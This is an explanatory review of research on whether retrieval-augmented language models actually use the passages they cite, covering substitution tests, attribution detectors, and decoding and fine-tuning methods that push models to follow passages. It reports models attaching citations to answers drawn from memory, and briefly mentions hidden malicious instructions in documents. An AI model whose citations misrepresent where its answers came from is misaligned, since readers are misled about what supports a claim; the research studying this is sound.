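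### Correct citations and faithful ones

The Berlin example comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. When a model answers from memory and then finds a document that fits, the paper calls the citation post-rationalised. Such a citation can be correct, like the one above, or wrong. If document 2 says only that Berlin has the best nightlife, a model that looks for the word "Berlin" might cite document 2 as well.

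A correct citation is useful even if the model added it afterwards, because the reader can still check the claim. But if a tax office raises a threshold and updates its web page, a model that answers from memory instead of reading the page may give the old figure and cite the updated page. Wallat and colleagues are also concerned about law and medicine, where documents are so complex that readers can't easily check whether they support the answer.

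Some systems write the answer first and search for supporting documents later, so their citations can't show where the answer came from. In others, the model reads the documents and writes the citations along with the answer. Those citations may show which documents the model relied on, but they aren't guaranteed to.

Wallat and colleagues tested a system of this second type, Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took short cited phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", from its answers to questions in Natural Questions, pasted each phrase onto the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The words "Emperor penguin" alone don't support a claim about penguins, so the model shouldn't cite the altered document for one.

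The new answer repeated the phrase in 63% to 70% of cases. Command R+ cited the altered document for the phrase 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

These results show that Command R+ often chooses citations by matching words, but they don't show where its answers came from. The model could have taken its answer about the emperor penguin from the right document and then attached the wrong citation number. To find out whether the documents affected the answer, a researcher has to change the relevant information in them and see whether the answer changes.

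### Replacing a value and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this by adapting entity substitution, which Longpre and colleagues had used to compare models, to individual claims in cited answers. Their test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them.
2. A program finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
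3. The program replaces that number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers the question again.

A claim counts as coming from the passages if the new answer gives the false number, and from memory if it gives the original one. For example, when asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, Qwen2.5 7B dated the film to 1977. After the program changed the year to 1952 in every passage, the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages. On another question, it followed the altered text and wrote that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967.

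Abbas and colleagues asked each of six models 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers. The models received the top five passages from a search.

| Model | Claims from memory | 95% interval | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 44% | 53% |
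| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 94% | 98% |

Larger Qwen models generally answered from memory more often, though the differences between the 3B, 7B and 14B models are less certain than the difference between the smallest and largest models. Llama 3.1 8B answered from memory about twice as often as the Qwen model of similar size.

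In models of 3 billion parameters or more, claims from memory carried a citation about as often as claims from the passages, so a reader can't tell them apart by whether they have a citation. None of the citations on memory claims could support the number in the claim, because the program had removed that number from every passage. Abbas and colleagues also cite a study of one 8-billion-parameter model in which shallow rules of thumb determined the citations, in parallel with the writing of the answer.

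The test covers only some claims. About 70% of the ASQA answers contained a suitable number, but far fewer did in two other question sets, ELI5 and QAMPARI. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rates of claims from memory in those two sets were 4.5% and 2.4%, based on four and three such claims. In 19% to 24% of the altered cases, the answer contained neither number, so the case received no label.

A label also describes the model's second answer more directly than its first. When the original passages and the model's memory both give 1977, the answer could have come from either. A model that first answered from memory may switch to 1952 when the passages are changed to give that date, and a model that first relied on the passages may answer from memory when the altered date looks wrong. The percentages therefore measure how often the model answers from memory when the passages contradict it, and only indirectly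 estimate how often it did so when the two agreed.

### Plausible dates and forgotten titles

How often a model kept the original date depended on how far the program moved it.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near (2 to 5 years) | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| Default (18 to 40 years) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| Far (120 to 200 years) | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model has good reason to reject a passage that dates a modern film to the nineteenth century. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to implausible evidence, and they think the near setting comes closest to measuring provenance. In that setting, Qwen2.5 7B's rate is about half its default rate.

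Qwen2.5 7B's rate stayed between 7.7% and 9.3% with one, three, five or ten passages. The number of worked examples in the prompt mattered more. The rate rose from 5.4% with no examples to 8.2% with two and 12.6% with four, possibly because the examples taught the model to cite more readily, which produced more claims to test.

An error in the first version of the test had a larger effect. The program changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. A model that answered "2016" could have read the year in the title, but the program labelled the answer as coming from memory. Abbas and colleagues discovered the error when people labelled 97 cases without seeing the program's labels. They disagreed with the program on 18 cases, 15 of them because of a visible title.

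They corrected the program and also dropped cases in which the question contained the value.

| Model | Question set | Corrected rate | Rate with the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ASQA | 15.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | ASQA | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ASQA | 8.2% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | QAMPARI | 2.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ELI5 | 4.5% | 14.7% |

The error roughly doubled the ASQA rates for the two Qwen models and inflated the QAMPARI and ELI5 rates even more.

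### Answers that object to the passage

Qwen2.5 14B often gave the altered value with a caveat about its accuracy. When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it repeated the date with citations, then added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues counted a case as an objection only if the answer also contained the original value. They found 140 such cases for Qwen2.5 14B, about a quarter of its answers, but only five for Llama 3.1 8B and one for Qwen2.5 7B.

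Qwen2.5 14B objected 193 times with the far setting and still objected 43 times when the program moved dates by only two to five years, so the objections weren't just reactions to impossible dates. The exact counts depend on a list of phrases that Abbas and colleagues wrote after reading this model's answers, so it may miss objections that other models word differently.

In the main results, these answers count as coming from the passages because they state the altered value. Leaving them out would raise Qwen2.5 14B's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. The date in these answers comes from the passage and the doubt from memory, so a single label can't fully describe their source.

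People found these cases hard to label too. Three annotators judged 120 of Qwen2.5 14B's answers. Where at least two of them agreed on a label, it matched the program's 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the program attributed the answer to the passages and the annotators attributed it to memory. In 15 of those, the answer followed the passage but included an objection to it.

### Checking whether the passage supports the claim

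Many citation checkers use an entailment model, a separate model that estimates whether one text follows from another. It should assign a high score when a passage supports a claim. Abbas and colleagues tried to use low scores as a sign that a claim had come from memory. The average AUROC was 0.51, which is no better than guessing, and three other entailment models did about as badly.

One proposed explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the answer passes the support check. This explanation holds when the passage and the model's memory agree, because the answer is then the same whichever source the model used.

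But one of their results has a simpler cause. The checker missed wrong numbers, which a better checker could catch. For Qwen2.5 7B, they ran the checker on only the cited passages, after the program had altered them. None of the passages cited for memory claims contained the claim's number, whereas 96.5% of those cited for the other claims did. The checker still gave the memory claims a higher average support score, 0.329 against 0.214.

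### Comparing probabilities with and without the passages

A more successful approach uses the model's own probabilities. The idea is that passages should make a large difference to a date the model didn't know and a small difference to one it already remembered. For a disputed value v, the change is

change = log p(v | question, passages) − log p(v | question)

Both probabilities are also conditioned on the part of the answer before v. A small change suggests that the value came from memory, and a large change suggests that it came from the passages.

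Suppose a model's answer contains two years, and treat each year as one token for simplicity. With the passages in the prompt, the model gives each year a probability of 95% and puts the other 5% on one alternative. Without the passages, it gives the first year 60% and one alternative 40%. For the second year, it spreads its probability evenly over 50 possible years, with 2% on each.

| | Remembered year | Unfamiliar year |
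| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability with passages | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability without passages | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Change in log probability | 0.46 | 3.86 |
| Entropy with passages | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Entropy without passages | 0.67 | 3.91 |
| Fall in entropy | 0.47 | 3.71 |

Entropy, given in nats in the table, measures how widely the model spreads its probability and is zero when the model is certain. Both measures clearly separate the two years, but only because they include the model's predictions without the passages. With the passages in the prompt, the model is equally confident about both years.

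The experiments show the same pattern. On five of the six models, neither the probability nor the entropy with passages reliably separated memory claims from the rest. The fall in entropy and another measure of the difference between the two distributions each had an average AUROC of 0.79. The change in log probability averaged about 0.77.

Abbas and colleagues compared these measures with several others on the same claims. None of the established methods was designed to identify provenance.

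| What the method measures | Mean AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Effect of the passages on the disputed token | 0.79 |
| Effect of the passages on the whole sentence or answer | 0.67–0.70 |
| Contribution of individual passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |

The disputed token gives a clearer signal than an average over the whole sentence. In "The film came out in 1977", the model could easily predict several of the words whether the year came from memory or the given text, so including them dilutes the difference.

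In practice, a detector wouldn't know which token was in dispute. When Abbas and colleagues had it score every number in Qwen2.5 7B's answers and take the most suspicious one, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

### What the model knew and what it used

A more basic weakness of the probability comparison is that it detects whether the model could have produced the answer without the passages, not whether it did. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original value unaided for 220 claims, but it followed the altered passages on 191 and kept the original value on 29. It also kept the original value on six of the 205 claims for which it couldn't produce that value unaided.

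Knowing the value therefore made the model more than four times as likely to answer from memory (13.2% against 2.9%). This difference explains much of the detector's success. When Abbas and colleagues looked only at claims the model already knew, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.65. Readers most need to know the source of these claims, since the model could have used either its memory or the given text.

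The detector would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 82 of 1,000 claims come from memory, as in Qwen2.5 7B's results, and the detector finds 60% of them while wrongly flagging 15% of the rest. It would flag about 49 claims correctly and 138 incorrectly, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be right.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of each error. If missing a memory claim is c times as costly as a false alarm, flagging claims is worthwhile only if

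share of flags that are correct > 1 / (1 + c)

If a false flag is as bad as a miss, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are correct. The highest share in the experiments was 45%, for Qwen2.5 14B, so flagging made matters worse for every model. If a miss is three times as bad as a false flag, the threshold falls to 25%, and flagging would have reduced Qwen2.5 14B's total weighted error by 32%. It still would not have helped three of the other models.

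Repeating the substitution test is a more direct way to check a single important answer. The model only has to generate one new answer, and the user doesn't need access to its probabilities but must be able to edit the retrieved passages. The result shows whether the model would follow a different value in the passages, which is often what the user wants to know.

### Deleting sentences from the prompt

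Context attribution methods try to identify the parts of a prompt that contributed to an answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this by deleting sentences and measuring how the probability of the original answer changes. The paper distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies what caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies what supports it. If a model makes a false claim because it misread a sentence, that sentence contributed to the claim but does not support it.

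Deleting one sentence at a time would be slow for a long document, so ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

log [p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here p is the probability of the original answer. Each v is 1 if its sentence is present and 0 if absent, and each w is that sentence's attribution score. The fitting method sets most scores to zero, because only a few sentences usually matter.

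Suppose b is −3 and two sentences have scores of 3 and 2. With both present, the right-hand side is 2, so the answer has a probability of about 88%. Removing the first sentence lowers the right-hand side to −1 and the probability to about 27%. Removing both lowers them to −3 and about 5%. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough to find the two influential sentences among 98.

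Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that these scores predicted the effects of deletions better than the alternatives they tested, including similarity of meaning and average attention. ContextCite also ranked malicious instructions hidden in a document as the most influential text more than 95% of the time. Deleting text is thus a good way to find which parts change an answer.

When Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5 7B with 64 random deletions per claim, it separated memory claims from the rest little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51. In principle, the method should be able to distinguish them, because no sentence in the given text should influence an answer from memory.

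Deletion probably has little effect because it leaves the model other ways to produce the same answer. If three passages give the year as 1977, the model can still read it after one is deleted. If the model also remembers the year, it can produce 1977 with no passages at all, even if it originally copied the date from one of them. Replacing the year in every passage makes the passages and the model's memory lead to different answers.

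### Attention to the passage

The methods above work by changing the prompt. Others look for signs of the source in the network's internal activity, often by measuring how much attention the model gives to the passage. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, calculate a ratio for each attention head as the model writes each token:

lookback ratio = A(context) / [A(context) + A(new)]

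A(context) is the head's average attention to a token in the prompt, and A(new) is its average attention to a token the model has already written in its answer. If these averages are 0.004 and 0.012, the ratio A(context) / (A(context) + A(new)) is 0.25. A low ratio means the head attends more to the model's own words than to the document. The method averages the ratios over a stretch of text and feeds them into a simple classifier.

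To train the classifier, Chuang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B summarise news stories and answer questions from documents. GPT-4o then marked the parts of each reply that the source text didn't support. A classifier trained on question answering scored an AUROC of 0.85 on marked passages from summaries, and one trained on summaries scored 0.82 on question answering. When the classifier had to search replies in blocks of eight tokens, both scores fell to 0.66. The method is still used, and *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring new models for misbehaviour, describes features built from the same ratio.

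These scores measure how well the classifier detects unsupported text, not how well it detects answers from memory. If a model writes "Warsaw" from memory and the document also names Warsaw, GPT-4o would mark the answer as supported. If the model misreads the document and writes "Lisbon", GPT-4o would mark the answer as unsupported, even though it didn't come from memory.

### Attention combined with feed-forward activity

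Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to measure a model's use of the passage and its use of memory separately. Their first score measures use of the passage. For each chosen attention head, they take the 10% of passage tokens that receive the most attention and compare their vectors with the vector of the token the model is writing. High similarity suggests that the model is using information from those tokens.

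The second score is meant to measure the model's use of memory. Earlier experiments suggested that feed-forward layers store facts, so Sun and colleagues apply the logit lens just before and just after a layer's feed-forward part and measure how much the predictions change. ReDeEP then predicts that an answer is unsupported when the memory score is high and the passage score is low.

ReDeEP's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.82 for three Llama models on RAGTruth, a collection of model replies in which people marked unsupported text. As with Lookback Lens, the labels indicate whether a reply is supported, not where it came from.

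The memory score is an uncertain measure of recall, because feed-forward layers also process information that attention has copied from the passage. A change they make to the model's prediction may not come from a stored fact. Sun and colleagues, who describe both scores as proxies, found that the memory score was lower when the model had learned the right answer than when it hadn't and gave an unsupported one. The score may therefore reflect late changes in an uncertain prediction more than successful recall.

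Abbas and colleagues didn't test methods based on attention or internal vectors, so it is still unknown whether Lookback Lens or ReDeEP would identify memory claims better than the probability comparison does. Comparing their AUROCs can't answer this because the labels differ.

### Probes trained on conflicts

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a network's internal values. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer from the prompt or from memory. This gave them labels for the source of an answer, which the detectors of unsupported text lack.

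The researchers first asked each model for thousands of facts without a passage and recorded its answers, right or wrong. They then put a statement contradicting each answer in the prompt, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", and asked the model to complete the fact again. They chose contradictory answers to which the model assigned a very low probability. If the model repeated the contradictory answer, they labelled its reply as coming from the prompt. If it gave its earlier answer, they labelled the reply as coming from memory. They discarded all other replies.

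The four models had 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters. Tighidet and colleagues trained each probe on some kinds of fact and tested it on another, with equal numbers of answers from the prompt and from memory, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The best probe reached 87%. It used the vector at the words that express the relation (such as "is a citizen of") in layer 15 of Pythia 1.4B. Feed-forward activity was more informative than attention output.

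As a control, they also trained probes on the first token of the prompt. The model processes that token before it reaches the false statement, so its vector can't reflect the conflict. Those probes did no better than chance, which makes it unlikely that the main probes had just learned which subjects tend to produce memory answers.

The probes predict the outcome of a conflict across different kinds of fact. But in a conflict, the answer usually reveals its source. In this example, "Japan" can only come from the prompt. A probe would be most useful when the passage and memory agree, but nobody has labels for the source in that case. A probe trained on conflicts might detect signs of the conflict that are absent when the sources agree.

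A model's use of a passage also may not always leave a trace in one place. Tighidet and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Monea and colleagues, which introduced the Fakepedia dataset and concluded that the processing of information from the prompt isn't confined to particular parameters.

### Computational Reality Monitoring

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case, in which the passage and the model's memory agree. Its method, Computational Reality Monitoring, takes its name from psychological research on how people distinguish what they perceived from what they imagined. The method compares the network's internal vectors with and without a document in the prompt.

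At each chosen layer, the method subtracts one vector from the other and measures the difference along a single direction. This gives one number per layer, and a classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the document was in the model's training data. On 250 Wikipedia passages, the AUROC averaged 0.84 across nine models, ranging from 0.71 to 0.95. Standard methods based on the probability of the text scored 0.55 to 0.60.

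The prediction is about whether the document was in the training data, not where the answer came from, a limit that Yu, Xing and colleagues acknowledge. A model trained on the document could answer from memory, but it may still use the copy in the prompt.

The method also may not detect training data at all. The passages labelled as training data come from Wikipedia before March 20, 2017, and those labelled as unseen come from after February 1, 2018. Newer passages mention newer events, people and years. Including a passage in the prompt brings this information into the network, and subtracting the vector computed without the passage leaves much of it in place. A classifier could therefore separate the two groups by learning to recognise newer text.

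The labels are also doubtful because all nine models came out in 2024, and their developers probably trained them on Wikipedia text from after February 2018. If so, their training data included many of the supposedly unseen passages too, and a difference in training can't explain how the classifier separated the groups so well.

Yu, Xing and colleagues ran several checks, but none removed the difference in dates. Matching passages by topic changed the AUROC by no more than 0.06 in three models, but two articles about football can still describe seasons several years apart. They also varied the wording of the prompts and shuffled the labels, and the shuffling reduced the result to chance. This shows that the classifier had found a real difference between the groups, but that difference could still be the age of the passages.

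Some of their other results fit this explanation. A classifier that used only the model's vector for the document, with no comparison between prompts, had an average AUROC of 0.76. For Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.78 for the full method. Much of the signal is available from the document alone, as we would expect if the classifier were recognising the document's content.

The method did work on a second dataset, of books, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97. But that dataset contrasts books in a known training collection with books outside it, and the two groups may differ in other ways, such as age or genre.

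On a third dataset, MIMIR, the method did no better than chance. Yu, Xing and colleagues attribute this to members and non-members coming from different collections of text. That explanation is strange, because different collections should be easier for a classifier to tell apart. Chance performance would make more sense if the two groups contained similar text, with no difference in date for the classifier to use.

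A fair test would use documents from the same months and randomly leave half of them out of a model's training data. Another would apply the method to a model that had seen neither group of Wikipedia passages. If the method still separated the two groups, training could not be the cause.

Even a method that passed both tests would show only that a document was in the model's training data. The Wikipedia article on Poland may appear there many times, and the model may still copy "London" from an altered version in the prompt.

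## Making models follow the passage

A developer who wants answers from the passage can reword the prompt, change how the system picks each token, or train the model further. They can also remove attention heads or add steering directions, as in the experiments above, but unlike rewording the prompt, these methods require access to the network's internals.

### Asking for Bob's opinion

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, tested several prompt wordings on passages in which the original answer had been replaced. One passage names "Bosco" instead of Lady Gaga as the performer at the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show. The plain prompt gives the passage and then the question. The opinion-based prompt puts the passage in quotation marks after "Bob said" and asks who performed "in Bob's opinion". The researchers reasoned that people can often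 answer a factual question from memory, but can't report someone's opinion without attending to what that person said.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, answered "Lady Gaga" both to the plain prompt and when the question ended with "based on the given text". It answered "Bosco" to the prompt about Bob.

The table gives this model's results on altered passages from Natural Questions, limited to questions it had answered correctly without a passage. Some prompts included up to 16 worked examples, with either original or altered passages.

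| Prompt | New answer | Old answer | Memorisation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 59.0% | 32.1% | 35.2% |
| "Based on the given text" | 71.9% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| Bob's opinion | 79.4% | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| Bob's opinion and an instruction to read the text | 79.1% | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| Plain, with original examples | 43.3% | 49.4% | 53.3% |
| Plain, with altered examples | 86.9% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
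| Bob's opinion, instruction and altered examples | 90.9% | 2.8% | 3.0% |

Altered examples helped more than any rewording. Original examples made the model rely more on memory, perhaps because it could answer many of them without reading the passage. Llama 2 7B's memorisation ratio also fell, from 44.6% with the plain prompt to 5.2% with all three changes.

The reworded prompt also changes what the user is asking. "Bosco" correctly reports what Bob said, no matter who performed, so the model can give that answer without accepting the passage as true. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a clearer question rather than better reading. The reworded prompt is still useful to a developer, and it did little harm when the passage was accurate. On the original passages, GPT-3.5's replies contained the correct answer 92.1% of the time with the plain prompt and 90.5% with Bob and the instruction.

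The same wording made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose "I don't know" when a passage lacked the answer. On a small set of news questions that offered this option, it chose it for 30.6% of the unanswerable questions with the plain prompt and 87.8% with Bob and the instruction, while still answering every answerable question correctly. Llama 2 7B reached 91.8% on the unanswerable questions once the prompt also contained examples, but it got only 43.5% of the answerable ones right because it was largely declining whether or not the passage had the answer.

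Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, counting only the questions that each could answer unaided. Larger models generally kept the old answer less often on these questions, but more often on the full set, because they could answer more of it unaided. The first comparison is uneven because it covers different questions for each model. The two smallest models could answer only 121 and 132 questions unaided, against 2,773 for the largest.

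### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, left the prompt alone and changed the decoding, which is the step that turns the model's probabilities into text. Their method, context-aware decoding (CAD), runs the model twice for every token, once with the passage and once without it. It then gives each possible token a weight:

weight = p(with passage) × [p(with passage) / p(without passage)]^a

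The ratio in brackets is large for tokens that the passage made more probable. The number a sets how much the ratio matters, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Taking logarithms turns the weight into a score:

score = (1 + a) × log p(with passage) − a × log p(without passage)

A softmax over these scores gives the new probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio is the same change in log probability that Abbas and colleagues used to detect answers from memory. CAD uses it to make the answer follow the passage more closely.

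Suppose the memorised answer is still the most probable one after the model has read the passage. For simplicity, assume also that each answer is one token and that a is 1.

| | Memorised answer | Passage answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability with the passage | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability without it | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Ratio | 0.67 | 20 |
| Weight | 0.4 | 8 |
| Share of the total weight | 5% | 95% |

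The passage made its own answer 20 times as probable, but that wasn't enough to put it ahead. CAD applies that increase a second time, which puts the passage's answer well ahead. With a = 0.5, it would still be ahead, with about 79% of the total.

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on Natural Questions (NQ) with the original documents, and on NQ-Swap, where the documents contain substituted answers. A third test, MemoTrap, replaces the passage with an instruction to give a familiar proverb an unfamiliar ending, such as completing "Better late than" with "early". The scores measure exact matches.

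| Test | LLaMA 30B, ordinary | LLaMA 30B, CAD | FLAN-T5 11B, ordinary | FLAN-T5 11B, CAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQ-Swap | 9.6% | 37.7% | 73.0% | 77.1% |
| NQ | 23.8% | 34.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| MemoTrap | 25.8% | 50.6% | 82.0% | 88.7% |

With CAD, LLaMA's score on NQ-Swap almost quadrupled. Its score also rose by ten points on NQ, where the documents are true and often agree with the model's memory, so CAD seems to have made LLaMA use its prompt better in general. FLAN-T5, which was already instruction-tuned, gained only four points on NQ-Swap and lost three on NQ. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to FLAN-T5's earlier training on NQ.

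### Harm when the passage and memory agree

If a passage changes no probabilities, the ratios all equal 1 and CAD has no effect. Real passages nearly always change some probabilities, even when they agree with the model's memory. For example, a passage might name Warsaw as Poland's capital and mention that Kraków used to be the capital. The model might give Warsaw a probability of 0.95 and Kraków 0.05 with the passage, and 0.9 and 0.001 without it. With a = 1, the weights are about 1 for Warsaw and 2.5 for Kraków. CAD would choose Kraków because the passage raised its probability by a larger factor, even though Warsaw is more probable with or without the passage.

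In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) found cases where context-aware decoding (CAD) changed a correct answer to a wrong one. One question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the answer, Michael Gambon, was in the passage. The model answered correctly without the passage, and again with it under ordinary decoding. With CAD, it answered "Richard Harris", the actor who had died.

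In *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hurts performance. They tested four open models on three ordinary question sets, where conflicts are uncommon, and on sets with deliberate conflicts. Here are the results for Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4o judging the answers. The last three methods, described below, adjust to the apparent conflict.

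| Decoding method | NQ | SQuAD | TriviaQA | NQ-Swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 67.4% | 87.2% | 88.6% | 47.2% |
| CAD | 51.0% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 56.0% |
| COIECD | 68.4% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 52.1% |
| AdaCAD | 65.2% | 87.1% | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DCRD | 73.4% | 88.9% | 88.0% | 65.3% |

CAD gained about nine points on questions where the passage conflicted with the model's memory and lost between 15 and 33 points on ordinary questions. It lowered every model's score on every set of ordinary questions, by about 20 points on average. The paper's text gives the average drop as 8.1%, but its reported results show a larger one. Mistral 7B fell from 75.3% to 23.3% on TriviaQA.

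Some of the lost answers may have started correctly and then gone wrong. The models could write up to 32 tokens, and the judge was told to reject any answer with information that neither the document nor the reference answer supported. A correct name followed by an invented detail could therefore count as wrong. Even so, applying CAD to every question is clearly a poor choice for these models when most passages agree with their memory.

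### Adjusting the strength

The obvious remedy is to make a small when there is little conflict. *AdaCAD* (2024) sets it separately for each token, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the passage. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) gives the formula:

a = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure used in the persuasion score described earlier. The result is zero when P and Q are identical and increases as they become more different.

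With base-2 logarithms, this gives a = 0.21 in the worked example of a conflict. The passage answer then gets about 58%, enough to win but far below the 95% it got with CAD. In the Kraków example, a is only 0.07, and Warsaw keeps about 93%. AdaCAD avoids the mistake there by making a much weaker correction everywhere. COIECD uses entropy to try to change only tokens that show signs of a conflict. CoCoA combines a measure of divergence, the change in entropy, and how clearly the passage favours a single token.

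Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding (DCRD), from Zhou, Li and colleagues, tries to predict a conflict before correcting anything. It measures how each attention head divides its attention between the passage and the words the model has generated, much as Lookback Lens does. If a small classifier predicts no conflict from those measurements, the model answers with ordinary decoding. Otherwise, DCRD applies a version of CAD whose strength also depends on attention.

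The experiments' settings let that strength vary only between 0.5 and 1, so the adjustable part is fairly close to plain CAD. An experiment with Llama 2 7B is consistent with this. On a mixture of conflicting and agreeing passages, CAD scored 77.5%, DCRD without its classifier 78.6%, and the full method 81.1%. The classifier was right about 85% of the time. When Zhou, Li and colleagues trained it on one dataset and used it on another, the final scores fell by one to four points.

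The classifier solves most of the problem on ordinary questions. DCRD beat ordinary decoding on ten of the twelve combinations of model and ordinary question set, tied on one, and lost by 0.6 points on the other. It takes about twice as long per question as CAD, 0.96 seconds against 0.50.

### Choosing a source instead of mixing two

Tao and Agrawal's method, NWCAD, rarely mixes the predictions made with and without the passage. At each token, it uses the prediction made without the passage if that prediction is confident and the passage barely changes it. Otherwise, it uses the ordinary prediction with the passage, provided one token has a clear enough lead. If neither condition holds, which happened for about 1% to 2% of tokens, it uses a contrastive method such as CoCoA. In a small test, removing this last step barely changed the scores.

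They tested it on NQ-Swap and on a set of passages with tempting but unhelpful details. For a question about when the United States normalised relations with China, one such passage mentions a major announcement in 1978. The right answer, January 1, 1979, was already in the model's memory. A decoder should follow the passage on NQ-Swap and keep the remembered answer on the second set, so no fixed preference for one source does well on both. The table gives exact matches.

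| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, distracting | Llama 3.1 8B, NQ-Swap | Llama 3.1 70B, distracting | Llama 3.1 70B, NQ-Swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No passage | 60.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Passage, ordinary decoding | 36.2% | 50.6% | 36.4% | 51.8% |
| CAD | 11.4% | 49.4% | 26.6% | 51.1% |
| AdaCAD | 31.4% | 51.2% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
| NWCAD | 66.0% | 54.6% | 46.0% | 68.8% |

CAD no longer helped on NQ-Swap. Both models were instruction-tuned and prompted to use only the references, so CAD may have had less to correct than in the original LLaMA. The adaptive methods still improved the larger model's results substantially.

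The improvement on distracting passages is less certain. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers by meaning, NWCAD's lead over ordinary decoding in the 8B model shrank from 30 points to one, while its lead on NQ-Swap stayed at four to five points. Scores also depend heavily on small choices about when a model may stop writing. With distracting passages, CoCoA scored 64.6% in the 8B model if the answer could end at any point and 17.6% if the program blocked an early ending.

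All these methods need the model's scores for the possible next tokens. OpenAI doesn't provide enough of them for GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.2, so Tao and Agrawal could test those models only with ordinary decoding. Both models answered some questions correctly without a passage but incorrectly when given one that added nothing useful.

### Training on altered and irrelevant passages

Further training can teach a model when to use the passage and when to use its memory. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a model should use the passage if it answers the question and rely on memory otherwise. The paper's method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), teaches this with four kinds of example.

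| Passage in the example | Reply the model learns to give |
| --- | --- |
| Contains the correct answer | The correct answer, marked "from context" |
| Altered to give a false answer | The false answer, marked "from context" |
| Doesn't answer the question | The model's own earlier answer, marked "irrelevant context" |
| None | The model's own earlier answer, marked "empty context" |

In one altered passage, officials dissolve the Warsaw Pact at a meeting in Russia instead of Hungary, and the model learns to answer "Russia".

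For irrelevant passages, the target is whatever the model answered before this training, even if that was wrong. Most question sets would use the correct answer instead. When that answer is in neither the passage nor the model's memory, training on it would teach the model that answers are often unrelated to the passage. Longpre and colleagues had found a similar effect when they trained T5 on badly chosen documents.

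Li, Rawat and colleagues applied KAFT to T5 and to Google's PaLM models, and tested it on altered passages about facts that all five of their models knew. After KAFT, the largest PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, gave the passage's answer 24 times as often as it did after ordinary training on data that included irrelevant passages. Because no rate can exceed 100%, the comparison model can have followed the passage at most about 4% of the time.

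Cleaner training data helped even without any altered passages.

| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer as the target even for irrelevant passages | 15% | 37% |
| Passage counts as relevant if it contains the answer's words | 20% | 51% |
| Stricter check that the passage supports the answer | 33% | 54% |
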